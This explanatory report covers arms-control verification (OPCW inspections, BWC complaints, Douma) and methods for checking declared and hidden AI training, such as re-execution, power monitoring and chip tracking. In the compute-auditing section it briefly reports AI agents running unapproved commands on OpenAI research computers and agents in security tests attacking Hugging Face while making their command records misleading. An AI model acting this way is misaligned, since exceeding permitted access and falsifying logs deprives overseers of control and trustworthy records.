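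The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block a challenge inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention, and three-quarters of its members, or 31, vote against the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, which is not yet in force, an inspection would instead go ahead only if 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council approved it.

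After the inspection, the Council considers whether there was a violation and whether the accuser abused its right to request one. If the accuser did abuse that right, the Council can consider making it pay for the inspection. An honest mistake is not necessarily abuse, so a government that requested an inspection because of a tip like the one about the Yinhe, and found only toys and pens, could reasonably argue that it had acted in good faith.

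As far as public records show, no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The risk of a fruitless search is probably a stronger deterrent than the rule against abusive requests, which carries a mild penalty. That risk probably discouraged requests over Syria. An accuser may also face a request in return. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants tougher action against Russia, noted in February that OPCW members had asked Moscow for clarification about its chemical weapons but had not opened a formal investigation.

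Ukraine has used a less confrontational route, inviting the OPCW to visit and test material from the Ukrainian side of the front. The OPCW has confirmed chemical agents in several such cases, while Ukraine has reported more than 10,000 attacks since 2023. These visits can establish what a munition contained and don't require Russia's consent, but they don't give inspectors access to Russian stocks.

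### Complaints about biological weapons

Under Article V of the BWC, members promise to consult each other about problems. Article VI lets them complain to the UN Security Council, requires complaints to include evidence, and obliges members to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.

In 1997 Cuba sought consultations over its claim that the United States had released *Thrips palmi*, a crop-damaging insect, from a crop-spraying aircraft that crossed Cuba the previous October. The United States replied that the pilot had only released smoke, to make the plane visible to a Cuban airliner. BWC members met in Geneva that August under a British chairman, who reported in December that they could not reach a definitive conclusion because the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed. The insect was already present elsewhere in the Caribbean, so its arrival in Cuba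 was weak evidence of an attack. Field samples might have helped early on, but nobody had the authority to investigate then.

Russia called a similar meeting in 2022 over its claims about Ukrainian laboratories, and again the members reached no agreement. In October it became the first state to use Article VI, asking the Security Council to set up a commission of Council members to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if no state with a veto had opposed it.

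The veto is a bigger obstacle when the charge is true. The Soviet Union could have blocked any Security Council investigation of Sverdlovsk, and any permanent member can protect itself or an ally in the same way.

Fear of false accusations helps to explain why the BWC still relies on these procedures. According to Findlay, when the United States rejected the draft inspection system in 2001, it worried that others might misread or deliberately misrepresent inspectors' findings and accuse it of violating the convention. This was a realistic concern because some US defensive research programmes were close to what the convention prohibits. But the United States has faced accusations even without inspectors.

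### Ways around the veto

Since the late 1980s, the UN Secretary-General has been able to investigate alleged chemical and biological attacks at the request of any UN member, without a Security Council vote. The investigators still need the consent of the state they want to enter. In 2013 the Syrian government asked for an investigation of an attack near Aleppo, and a UN team was in Damascus when the sarin attack on Ghouta took place. The team reported "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets had delivered sarin there, a standard of proof that in American law falls between the usual civil and criminal standards. The team had no mandate to say who had fired the rockets.

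The UN disarmament office (UNODA) drew lessons from the mission in *A lessons-learned exercise for the United Nations Mission*. In *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*, Åke Sellström, who led the team, lists distrust among non-Western states, disinformation and poor training of inspectors among the remaining problems.

The joint mechanism could name the perpetrators, but it depended on the Security Council for its mandate. Russia had helped create it, then ended it with three vetoes in autumn 2017. The Russian International Affairs Council's *The End of OPCW-UN mechanism* attributes the vetoes to Russia's disappointment with the Khan Shaykhun report and with the panel's failure to visit the site. The panel had explained that armed groups made a visit dangerous and that someone had filled the crater with concrete. The timing also weakens the paper's explanation, because Russia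 cast its first veto on 24 October, two days before the Council received the report.

In June 2018 the CWC's members, none of which has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia argued that the decision exceeded the OPCW's powers and refused to assist the team set up to do this. The Trench, a specialist blog on chemical and biological weapons, noted that the team could not reopen incidents the joint mechanism had already judged.

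### The Douma investigation

On 7 April 2018, during a government offensive, 43 people died in an apartment building in Douma, near Damascus. A gas cylinder lay on the building's roof terrace and another on a bed in a second building. The United States, Britain and France blamed Syria and fired missiles at Syrian sites on 14 April. OPCW inspectors did not reach the buildings until a week after the strikes, so the three countries punished Syria before any international body had made a finding.

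In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The mission considered it "possible" that the cylinders were the source. It had no mandate to say who was responsible, but a cylinder dropped from the air would implicate the government, which controlled the helicopters.

Two former OPCW employees disputed the findings. Someone leaked an engineering assessment in which one of them argued that there was a "higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed". If so, rebels might have staged the attack. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, WikiLeaks also published internal emails and an early draft of the OPCW's report. The OPCW replied that both men had played peripheral roles early in the investigation and had not seen enough of the evidence. This reply might explain how they could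 be mistaken, but it did not address the engineering argument. The OPCW had commissioned three expert reports but had not published them, so outsiders could not compare the two sides' calculations.

The identification team gave a detailed answer in January 2023, in its report on Douma. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders (OPCW, 2023). The team brought in two specialists in impacts and trajectories who were new to the case, simulated almost 80,000 trajectories and commissioned tests with replica cylinders.

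The dissenting assessment had found that a cylinder falling onto the roof terrace should have gone right through the concrete, whereas the real one had stopped in the hole. But the calculation assumed a drop from at least 500 metres without giving a reason, so it was evidence only against a high drop. The team's experts found that a fall from about 175 metres could explain the damage if the cylinder hit the terrace floor directly.

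The dissenting assessment had also argued that the bedroom cylinder could not have fitted through the hole in the ceiling with its valve intact. The hole was 166 cm long, and the cylinder with its metal frame had originally measured 167.5 cm. The experts estimated that the impact had crushed the frame to about 150 cm, which would have let the cylinder through.

They also tested whether someone could have dropped this cylinder from the taller building next door, about 16 metres above the roof. An object falling that far lands at no more than about 18 metres a second, but the cylinder needed at least 50 to break through the concrete. The replica did not break through. Staging the scene by hand would have meant carrying assemblies of nearly 300 kg up several flights of stairs at two sites, during heavy shelling, without anyone noticing.

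The team's weakest explanation is of how the second cylinder ended up on the bed, which was not under the hole. The experts thought that it could have bounced off the floor and turned around, but they showed only that this was possible. Air delivery is still the better account because it requires one odd bounce, while staging requires two suitable holes, a lot of heavy lifting and another source for the gas that killed 43 people. Flight observers also recorded at least five helicopters circling over Douma in the half hour when witnesses said the attack happened.

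Robinson, in *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*, calls the report another attempt to cover up the truth. Earlier, a Russian foundation told a UN meeting that hundreds of residents had provided proof that there was no chemical attack (United Nations, 2020). Those residents were living under the accused government, and the OPCW had received reliable reports that people with knowledge of the attack faced threats.

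The OPCW could have reduced the damage by publishing the dissenting analysis in 2019 together with its own experts' calculations. Instead, people argued from leaked documents for almost four years. By then some of the evidence was gone. Syria had told the OPCW in 2018 that it was storing the cylinders safely for its own investigation, but in July 2021 it reported that they had been destroyed.

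## How reliable are checks on declared AI data centres?

In tests, the best checks find nearly all undeclared training and rarely flag honest work. But researchers have run those tests only on single chips or in simulations, and some other checks exist only as designs. None could support an accusation by itself today.

A declared data centre is easier to check than a hidden one because inspectors know where it is and can install equipment there. They need to establish that its chips did the declared work and nothing else.

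| Check | What it observes | Honest events that could set it off | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed records | Whether a record has changed since the operator filed its fingerprint | A lost, damaged or re-saved file | The cryptography is in everyday use, but complete logs of AI work are only a proposal |
| Re-execution | Whether a declared job gives the declared result again | An unrecorded software update | Prototypes for running finished models |
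| Power readings | How much energy the chips used, and in what pattern | A new kind of job, or a change in cooling | Laboratory tests and simulations |
| Network taps | The data that chips send each other | Backups and repeated transmissions | Designs |
| Security features in chips | Which software a chip is running | A faulty update | Some are on sale, but rival states could not yet rely on them |

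### Records that the operator cannot rewrite

The company or agency that runs the data centre could log every job with its code, data, chips and running time, but it could rewrite the log after learning which part the inspectors want to see.

Cryptographic commitments prevent this. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, or fingerprint, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. The operator gives the inspectors the fingerprints as the jobs run and keeps the files. The inspectors can later ask for a particular file, compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one they received, without seeing the other files.

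A mismatch proves that the file changed, but the cause could be a failing disk or a program that re-saved old logs in a new format, rather than tampering. An operator who filed a false record from the start would pass, because a match proves only that the record is the one the operator filed. Even so, commitments would have made it harder for Iraq to adjust its production figures to match the inspectors' total, because it would have had to file the figures first.

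### Why a repeated job gives different numbers

Inspectors can test whether a data centre's record of a computing job is true by rerunning part of the job, a method called re-execution. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which they call "a tall order".

Running the same job twice can give slightly different numbers because computers round their results, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004 and rounds that to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip,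 the software version and the batch size (the number of requests the chip handles together).

Inspectors who counted every difference between two results as a mismatch would flag almost everyone, so they need a tolerance, a limit on how large a difference they will accept. A wide tolerance protects honest operators, but it also lets cheats hide work within the permitted error and blame real discrepancies on rounding.

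There is disagreement about how much undeclared work could pass as normal error. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* puts the tolerance of current prototypes at 1% and argues that an undeclared model could therefore produce 1% of a server's output without arousing suspicion. A critic replied that the normal error applies to each token, the word fragment that a language model produces at each step. About 1% of the tokens in an honest answer should differ, but an answer from the wrong model would differ in far more places, so inspectors who scored whole answers would notice. This seems a good reply where whole answers are substituted. Small changes within each answer would be harder to spot, though inspectors could also measure how unlikely each changed token was.

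Better records might make the tolerance unnecessary. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, repeatedly ran the same models on the same type of chip, with the same software and batch size. The results were identical to the last bit, even on different cards from different cloud providers. Major updates to a software library changed some internal values by 1–5%. The only random differences came from a few routines that add up parallel results in whatever order they arrive, and modern software rarely uses these.

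Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit of the output of several Nvidia chips. If operators recorded the batch size, one extra number for each pass through the model, inspectors could demand an exact match. False alarms would then come mainly from bookkeeping errors, such as an operator logging the wrong software version.

These results apply to inference (running a finished model), not training. Each training step changes the model, so to repeat a step, inspectors would need a copy of the model saved just before it.

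### How many samples to check

Re-running all the declared work would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would check time windows picked at random. If 5% of windows contain undeclared work, each check has a 95% chance of missing it, but 59 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one such window (1 − 0.95^59 = 95.2%).

Now suppose that 1% of honest windows also fail to match, for innocent reasons. An honest operator would then have a 55% chance (0.99^59) of passing all 59 checks. If inspectors treated a single mismatch as proof of cheating, they would accuse about 45% of honest operators. And if few operators cheat, then by Bayes' rule most of the accused would be innocent.

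The 95% figure assumes that there are many windows, that the operator can't predict which ones the inspectors will choose, and that a check always detects undeclared work. If a check detected it only half the time, the chance of finding any undeclared work would fall to 78%, and the inspectors would need 119 checks to get back to 95%. With that many checks, an honest operator would have a 70% chance of at least one mismatch.

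The 45% figure assumes that honest mismatches are independent. They often won't be, since one unrecorded software update could make every window in a week fail. Inspectors should treat such a cluster as one event with one explanation until they learn otherwise, just as several positives from one contaminated laboratory count as a single piece of evidence.

A better rule is to check more windows and tolerate a few mismatches. When inspectors check 200 windows and open an inquiry only if they find at least six mismatches, an honest operator has a 1.6% chance of facing an inquiry, while one who hides work in 5% of windows has a 98% chance. For an operator who hides work in only 2% of windows, the chance falls to 55%.

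Whether a hidden share of 2% or 5% matters depends on the size of the site. The data centre with 100,000 H100 chips in the earlier example would need about 19 months to reach 10^26 operations if it used only 5% of its time. A site with a million such chips could hide the same run in about two months. Inspectors therefore need to be able to detect smaller shares of hidden work at larger sites.

### Adding up the energy

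Compute accounting means checking that the declared jobs account for all the work the chips could have done. Power readings should help, because every operation uses energy, and inspectors can put a meter where the operator can't tamper with it.

The difficulty is that some operations use more energy than others. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.8 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on an Nvidia A100 chip. Most of the variation came from the number format (how many bits the chip uses for each number), and some came from the data being processed. Even an idle A100 drew from 63 watts when cold to 96 watts just after heavy work.

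In Kimpson and colleagues' method, inspectors raise an alarm only if the site uses more energy than the declared work could ever need. This protects honest operators well, but it lets a cheat use any uncertainty in the energy estimate to hide undeclared work. The researchers calculated the most work that could stay hidden, as a share of what the chip could do in its declared number format.

| What the inspectors know | Largest share that could stay hidden |
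|---|---|
| The energy used and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-execution | 0.34 |
| Also that any hidden work resembles two measured AI workloads | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was never cold during the period | 0.059 |

The first figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. These figures are worst cases that a real cheat might not achieve. But when the researchers built runs that used the same energy as honest ones, they hid work equivalent to up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

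The result in the second row cannot be achieved for now. Re-execution gives the right energy use only if the inspectors also know how fast the chip was running, and no method of observing that from outside is ready for use. Without that information, the figure stays at about 1.

If the same shares applied to 100,000 H100s at peak speed, a site could hide 10^26 operations in about 34 days at a share of 0.34, or in a little over six months at 0.059. These are rough estimates, and the true figures could be quite different, because the paper measured only A100s and gives no formula for a whole site.

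### Recognising training by its power use

Power readings may be better for identifying the kind of work a chip is doing than for measuring the amount. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces. Their software distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98% using the chips' own sensors, but the operator controls those sensors and could falsify their readings.

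An accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the mistakes were false alarms. Accuracy also fell when the researchers disguised the training. For the hardest disguises, Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate dropped to 43%. Gargiulo and Kulp's first test caught between 48% and 88% of the disguised training, and a second test brought their detection rate back to at least 98%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that learns only the declared work and flags everything else. The test used one H200 GPU and 23.4 hours of recordings. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of five-second windows when the chip was generating text and 0.1% when it was idle. Every false flag during text generation came in the first window of a run, so starting an honest job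 can trigger a false alarm.

Because isolated flags are common, Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when it flags three of five consecutive windows. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if 100,000 chips each raised alarms that often, inspectors would face more than 11,000 an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips or act only on alarms that persist.

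The monitor also depends on good baseline recordings. With a baseline recorded in a single session, it wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. When Kimpson left a declared type of work out of the baseline, the monitor flagged all of it. Inspectors would notice that failure, but they would not notice if the operator had secretly run training during the baseline recording, because the monitor would then treat training as normal and not flag it.

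Kimpson suggests testing the monitor by running a known training workload on the chip, much as the OPCW sends its laboratories samples with known contents. The test workload has to be hard to distinguish from declared workloads, since a weakened monitor may still detect obvious training.

An alarm shows only that the chip did something different from its declared work. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during ordinary non-AI computing. It also flagged a training run that threw away every update and so produced no model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which calls for an investigation.

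### One meter for a whole building

Inspectors may find it easier to get a meter on a building's power supply than a probe on every chip. When thousands of chips train one model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software to follow this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so at that rate an honest site would have about three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore combined evidence from successive periods, and only three of 2,000 simulated honest days then produced an alarm.

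The combined method caught 87% of runs within a day, even with the best disguise tested. In a small trial, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model to the same standard.

Some honest activity has a rhythm similar to that of training, including large batches of questions that a model answers overnight, scientific programs that run in cycles, and the chips' power management. Inspectors could list the rhythms that each site produces when it isn't training, but an operator who knew the list could try to make training match one of them. The simulations based their training pattern on published descriptions, but the researchers had to design the pattern for honest inference themselves and did not check it against a real site, so the false-alarm rate is the less certain of the two results.

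### Network taps and features inside the chips

A network tap copies the data that passes between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared job. This would give inspectors much more information than a power reading. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add taps to existing data centres, but list both the taps and the software to analyse the traffic as still to be developed. Nobody can measure a tap's error rate until both exist. Backups, repeated transmissions and repairs all create traffic that a declaration might leave out, so the false-alarm rate would depend heavily on how much detail the operator had to declare.

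Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler option that limits the network instead of reading its traffic. Groups of perhaps 128 chips would have fast connections to each other and very slow connections to everything else, so they could still answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. This could work with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. It can't produce a false accusation about what the chips were doing, but it would also prevent permitted large-scale training on them.

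Some chips already have security features that could, in principle, let them keep a trustworthy log of their activity. Secure boot stops a chip from starting with software that lacks an approved signature. Confidential computing encrypts the chip's work so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and lets the chip report which software it is running. Baker and colleagues expect this kind of logging to eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

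At present, a government would have to trust a chip that its rival may have designed, built or tampered with. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could forge its reports. The forged reports would look perfect, so the check could fail without anyone noticing. A faulty update might also stop reports from a chip that nobody had tampered with. Baker and colleagues warn that operators may have to replace insecure chips.

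### Auditing a company's use of compute

Two proposals from November 2026 would apply checks to AI companies before any treaty exists. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research and serving customers. Outside auditors would have to verify that the compute they can see follows the reported division and that the company isn't using additional compute elsewhere.

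In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a way to report and audit how a company uses its AI chips. The company logs every job, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. Software and staff then sort the jobs into research that makes AI more capable and everything else. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects. An auditor checks the result.

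Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure. That figure is their own untested estimate. It depends on the logs being complete and on the company and the auditor sorting jobs the same way. Dean and Larsen concede that the line between the two kinds of research is hard to define. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

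An error of 6% could be large compared with the limit being checked. Larsen and Dean discuss a cap of 15% of compute on research that makes AI more capable. If the 6% means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company at the cap could appear to be using 21%, and a company using 21% could appear to be at the cap. Idle chips make up 7% of the total in the proposal's example, so misjudging them could account for much of the error.

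Dean and Larsen list deception by executives among the remaining risks, along with schemes that a company's leaders know nothing about. A breach can also occur without anyone in the company intending it, as happened in July 2026, when AI agents ran unapproved commands on OpenAI's research computers. Investigators would have to tell an unintended breach from a concealed one, as they would with a training run that accidentally exceeded its threshold.

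A log of which person or agent started each job would help only if the agents can't alter it. In another July incident, agents in OpenAI's security tests attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Some of them found ways to make records of their commands misleading, according to Gans and Holden's *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (2026).

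## Can undeclared AI training be found without accusing the innocent?

Outsiders can probably find a large undeclared data centre if nobody has tried to hide it. Smaller or well-hidden sites are much harder to find, and the clues that point to them also turn up at sites where nobody has broken a rule. Inspectors have to search a whole country, starting from a list of declared sites that may be incomplete.

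### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies can make the chips. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, a violator would have to use stolen chips or ones it already had when the agreement began. Baker and colleagues add that data centres need many other specialised parts, so those suppliers' records could also reveal a hidden site.

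Nobody has tracked the existing chips that closely. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, uses estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows the AI industry. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and had located the data centres that house 15%. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would leave roughly a million chips unexplained, which sets an approximate upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. But a million H100s could reach 10^26 operations in about three days, by the same calculation that gave 29 days for 100,000.

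The 20.2 million in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* are H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million. The totals come mainly from sellers' revenue, analysts' estimates and press reports, and they leave out unsold stock. The Chinese figure also leaves out smuggled chips, which are presumably still counted under their first buyer. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal who uses it, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use.

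The 15% figure is out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, when the database covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered. Epoch's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 the database covered 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites. Its *Methodology* gives 46% for 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The increase shows how much a research group can find with public records and commercial satellite images. But most of these sites are in the United States, and many were found through company announcements or the news, so the increase is weak evidence that the same methods would find a site that a government wanted to hide.

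### Looking for buildings

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outside the building or on the roof. Epoch AI's analysts look for rows of cooling units with fans, along with backup generators and an electrical substation. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, roughly the power 10,000 H100s need. Below that size, the cooling equipment looks increasingly ordinary.

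| H100-class chips | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units, on a site that fits in a shipping container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, in which software that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to fix a limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller data centres. They also assume that nobody is hiding the site. They think a state that tried to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection. The analysis also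 doesn't show how many factories or warehouses the software would mistake for data centres.

Even analysts who know where to look can misread images of data centres. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Its estimates of the electricity supply for computing at a site are now within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. An honest state that declared 100 megawatts could therefore appear to have 140, and a rival that trusted the image over the declaration might accuse it of hiding about 40,000 chips.

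### Following the electricity

A data centre draws power day and night, while most businesses use much less after closing time. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and bitcoin mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. A bitcoin mine also needs a lot of cooling, so it could set off both the satellite check and the power check, which means the two checks are not fully independent.

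*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines how well American electricity data could reveal groups of just 16 H100s, a size that one proposed treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a group draws about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 homes. On its own meter, it would stand out because its load hardly varies. Only 6 of the 796 larger commercial buildings with measured data had an average load above 90% of their peak. If that share held for all 492,000 American commercial buildings in the same size range, inspectors would have about 3,700 innocent buildings to check. A national computer model of the building stock suggests only about eight. The measured buildings were not a representative sample, so the true number is uncertain, but even 3,700 visits would be manageable if nobody treated a visit as an accusation.

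Utilities already search for hidden electricity use. In British Columbia, the power company compared the electricity supplied to each part of the network with what the meters recorded, and cut cannabis growers' electricity theft by more than 80%. Sacramento's utility gave the police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average, and a digital rights group sued. High electricity use has many lawful causes, so such a list is better suited to a private inquiry than to a police visit.

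Parshall's method depends on accurate electricity data. A government could use it to police its own companies, but a government that was cheating would control the meters and could generate power off the grid. Satellites are more useful against such a state because they can observe it without anyone's permission.

### Smaller sites and lower thresholds

A lower compute threshold makes hidden training harder to detect, because a cheater needs fewer chips to break the rule. Fewer chips fit in a smaller building with less cooling and fewer staff who might reveal the training. More ordinary buildings also resemble a site that small.

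Training spread over several sites has the same effect. Developers usually train a model in one building because the chips exchange results after every step. Newer methods let separate groups of chips each train a copy of the model and combine the copies only occasionally, over much slower connections. Simulations in Parshall's paper suggest that this adds little work unless there are many sites with limited memory and slow links. A site with 10,000 H100s is around the limit of reliable satellite detection. Ten such sites could do nearly as much as one site with 100,000, and reach 10^26 operations in about a month.

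Training algorithms are becoming roughly three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 10^25 in two years, so a threshold meant to cover equally capable models would have to fall just as fast.

In a calculation for the United States, Parshall assumed that a cheat hides groups of 16 chips among the roughly 235,000 businesses big enough to mask the extra power use. Inspectors visit businesses at random and want a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden group within two years.

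| Operations in the hidden run | Hidden sites needed | Inspections a year | Businesses per hidden site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 | 180 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 | 1,800 |
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 | 18,000 |

These figures agree with the formula that nuclear inspectors use to choose samples. The American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so the last row is expensive but possible. For a run of 10^26 operations, inspectors would make about 5,300 visits in two years and could expect to find three hidden sites. More than 99.9% of the visits would be to innocent businesses, so this could work only if the visits were as routine as safety inspections. These numbers hold only if inspectors recognise a hidden group whenever they visit one. If they overlooked half, they would need about twice as many visits.

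Spreading training across many sites makes it harder to keep secret, because each site needs a host and servers need repairs. A network of 131 sites would involve technicians, electricians and business owners, any of whom might talk. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) also suggests monitoring customs data and large financial transactions. A state could reduce the risk of leaks by using military sites and staff with security clearances, as the Soviet Union did. Tips would still need checking because they can be wrong, as in the Yinhe case.

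### Missing chips with innocent explanations

A chip that inspectors can't find may be in a warehouse, on a ship or in a scrapyard. Some chips seem missing only because they haven't been installed yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 but only 16 million were running, assuming a three-month delay between sale and use. This gap of 4 million is almost as large as the 4.5 million without a traced owner, although they are not the same chips.

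Ambiguous counting units can also make chips seem to be missing. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 processors, but Epoch AI finds that industry sources who write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 processors. An inspector who took the phrase literally would look for 100,000 processors and conclude that half were missing.

Owners also resell and rent out chips. A CBS News investigation, summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Even if a deal was lawful, the first buyer's records would no longer show who was using the chips.

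Small percentage errors matter when the total is large. Suppose a state has two million H100s, and the standard error of an honest count is 2%, or 40,000 chips. If the secretariat queried only gaps larger than two standard errors, as nuclear inspectors often do, it would ignore a shortfall of up to 80,000 chips. That many H100s could reach 10^26 operations in about 36 days. With a lower threshold, the secretariat would query honest states more often. A better solution is to count chips individually by serial number, which inspectors can't do with plutonium powder or bacterial growth medium.

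UNSCOM's gap was much stronger evidence of cheating than the gap in the worldwide chip figures. Its inspectors knew how much growth medium Iraq had imported and how little Iraqi hospitals needed, so the missing tonnes had hardly any innocent explanation. The chip gap is the difference between two estimates, and no owner has to explain a shortfall. It would be large even if nobody were cheating, so its likelihood ratio is probably not far above 1. A full inventory under an agreement would be closer to UNSCOM's accounts, but states could then face Iraq's problem of being unable to prove what they had destroyed. To avoid this, they would need to record the serial numbers of broken chips and let inspectors see the chips before scrapping them.

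### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

The accusations against the Chinese AI company DeepSeek show how a charge about hidden chips develops in public, though they concern American export controls, not a treaty, and DeepSeek never promised to declare its chips.

DeepSeek said it had trained its early models on Nvidia's H800, a chip that was legal to sell to China for about a year, until October 2023. In testimony to Congress in 2025, the policy analyst Gregory Allen pointed out that the company had a reason to lie, since admitting to using the more powerful H100 would have meant admitting to breaking American law. But an honest company would have given the same answer, so DeepSeek's statement is weak evidence either way. In June 2025 a State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to get around American export controls through shell companies. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek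 had acquired H800s lawfully, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*.

A critic of DeepSeek provided some support for its account. In January 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican head of the House China committee, cited Nvidia records that linked DeepSeek's R1 model to H800s, as reported in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). The records don't rule out that DeepSeek also used other chips.

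By then DeepSeek faced a new accusation involving Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited six unnamed people who said DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwells. Nvidia called the alleged smuggling scheme "farfetched" and said it had seen no substantiation, according to *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled NVIDIA Chips*.

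In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the chips but, according to Arab News, would not say how the government knew about the training. If it did remove them, finding no traces would have been weak evidence against the charge, and outsiders had no way to test the rest of it. The six sources and the officials may also have relied on the same intelligence, in which case they would count as fewer independent sources.

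In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (DePue, 2026) presented evidence that outsiders can check. It examined the published weights of Chinese models, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Before training, a computer sets the weights to random values, in a pattern that depends partly on the chip that generates them. Traces of that pattern can survive training. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched an older Nvidia generation. The researchers reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips for two of the six, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

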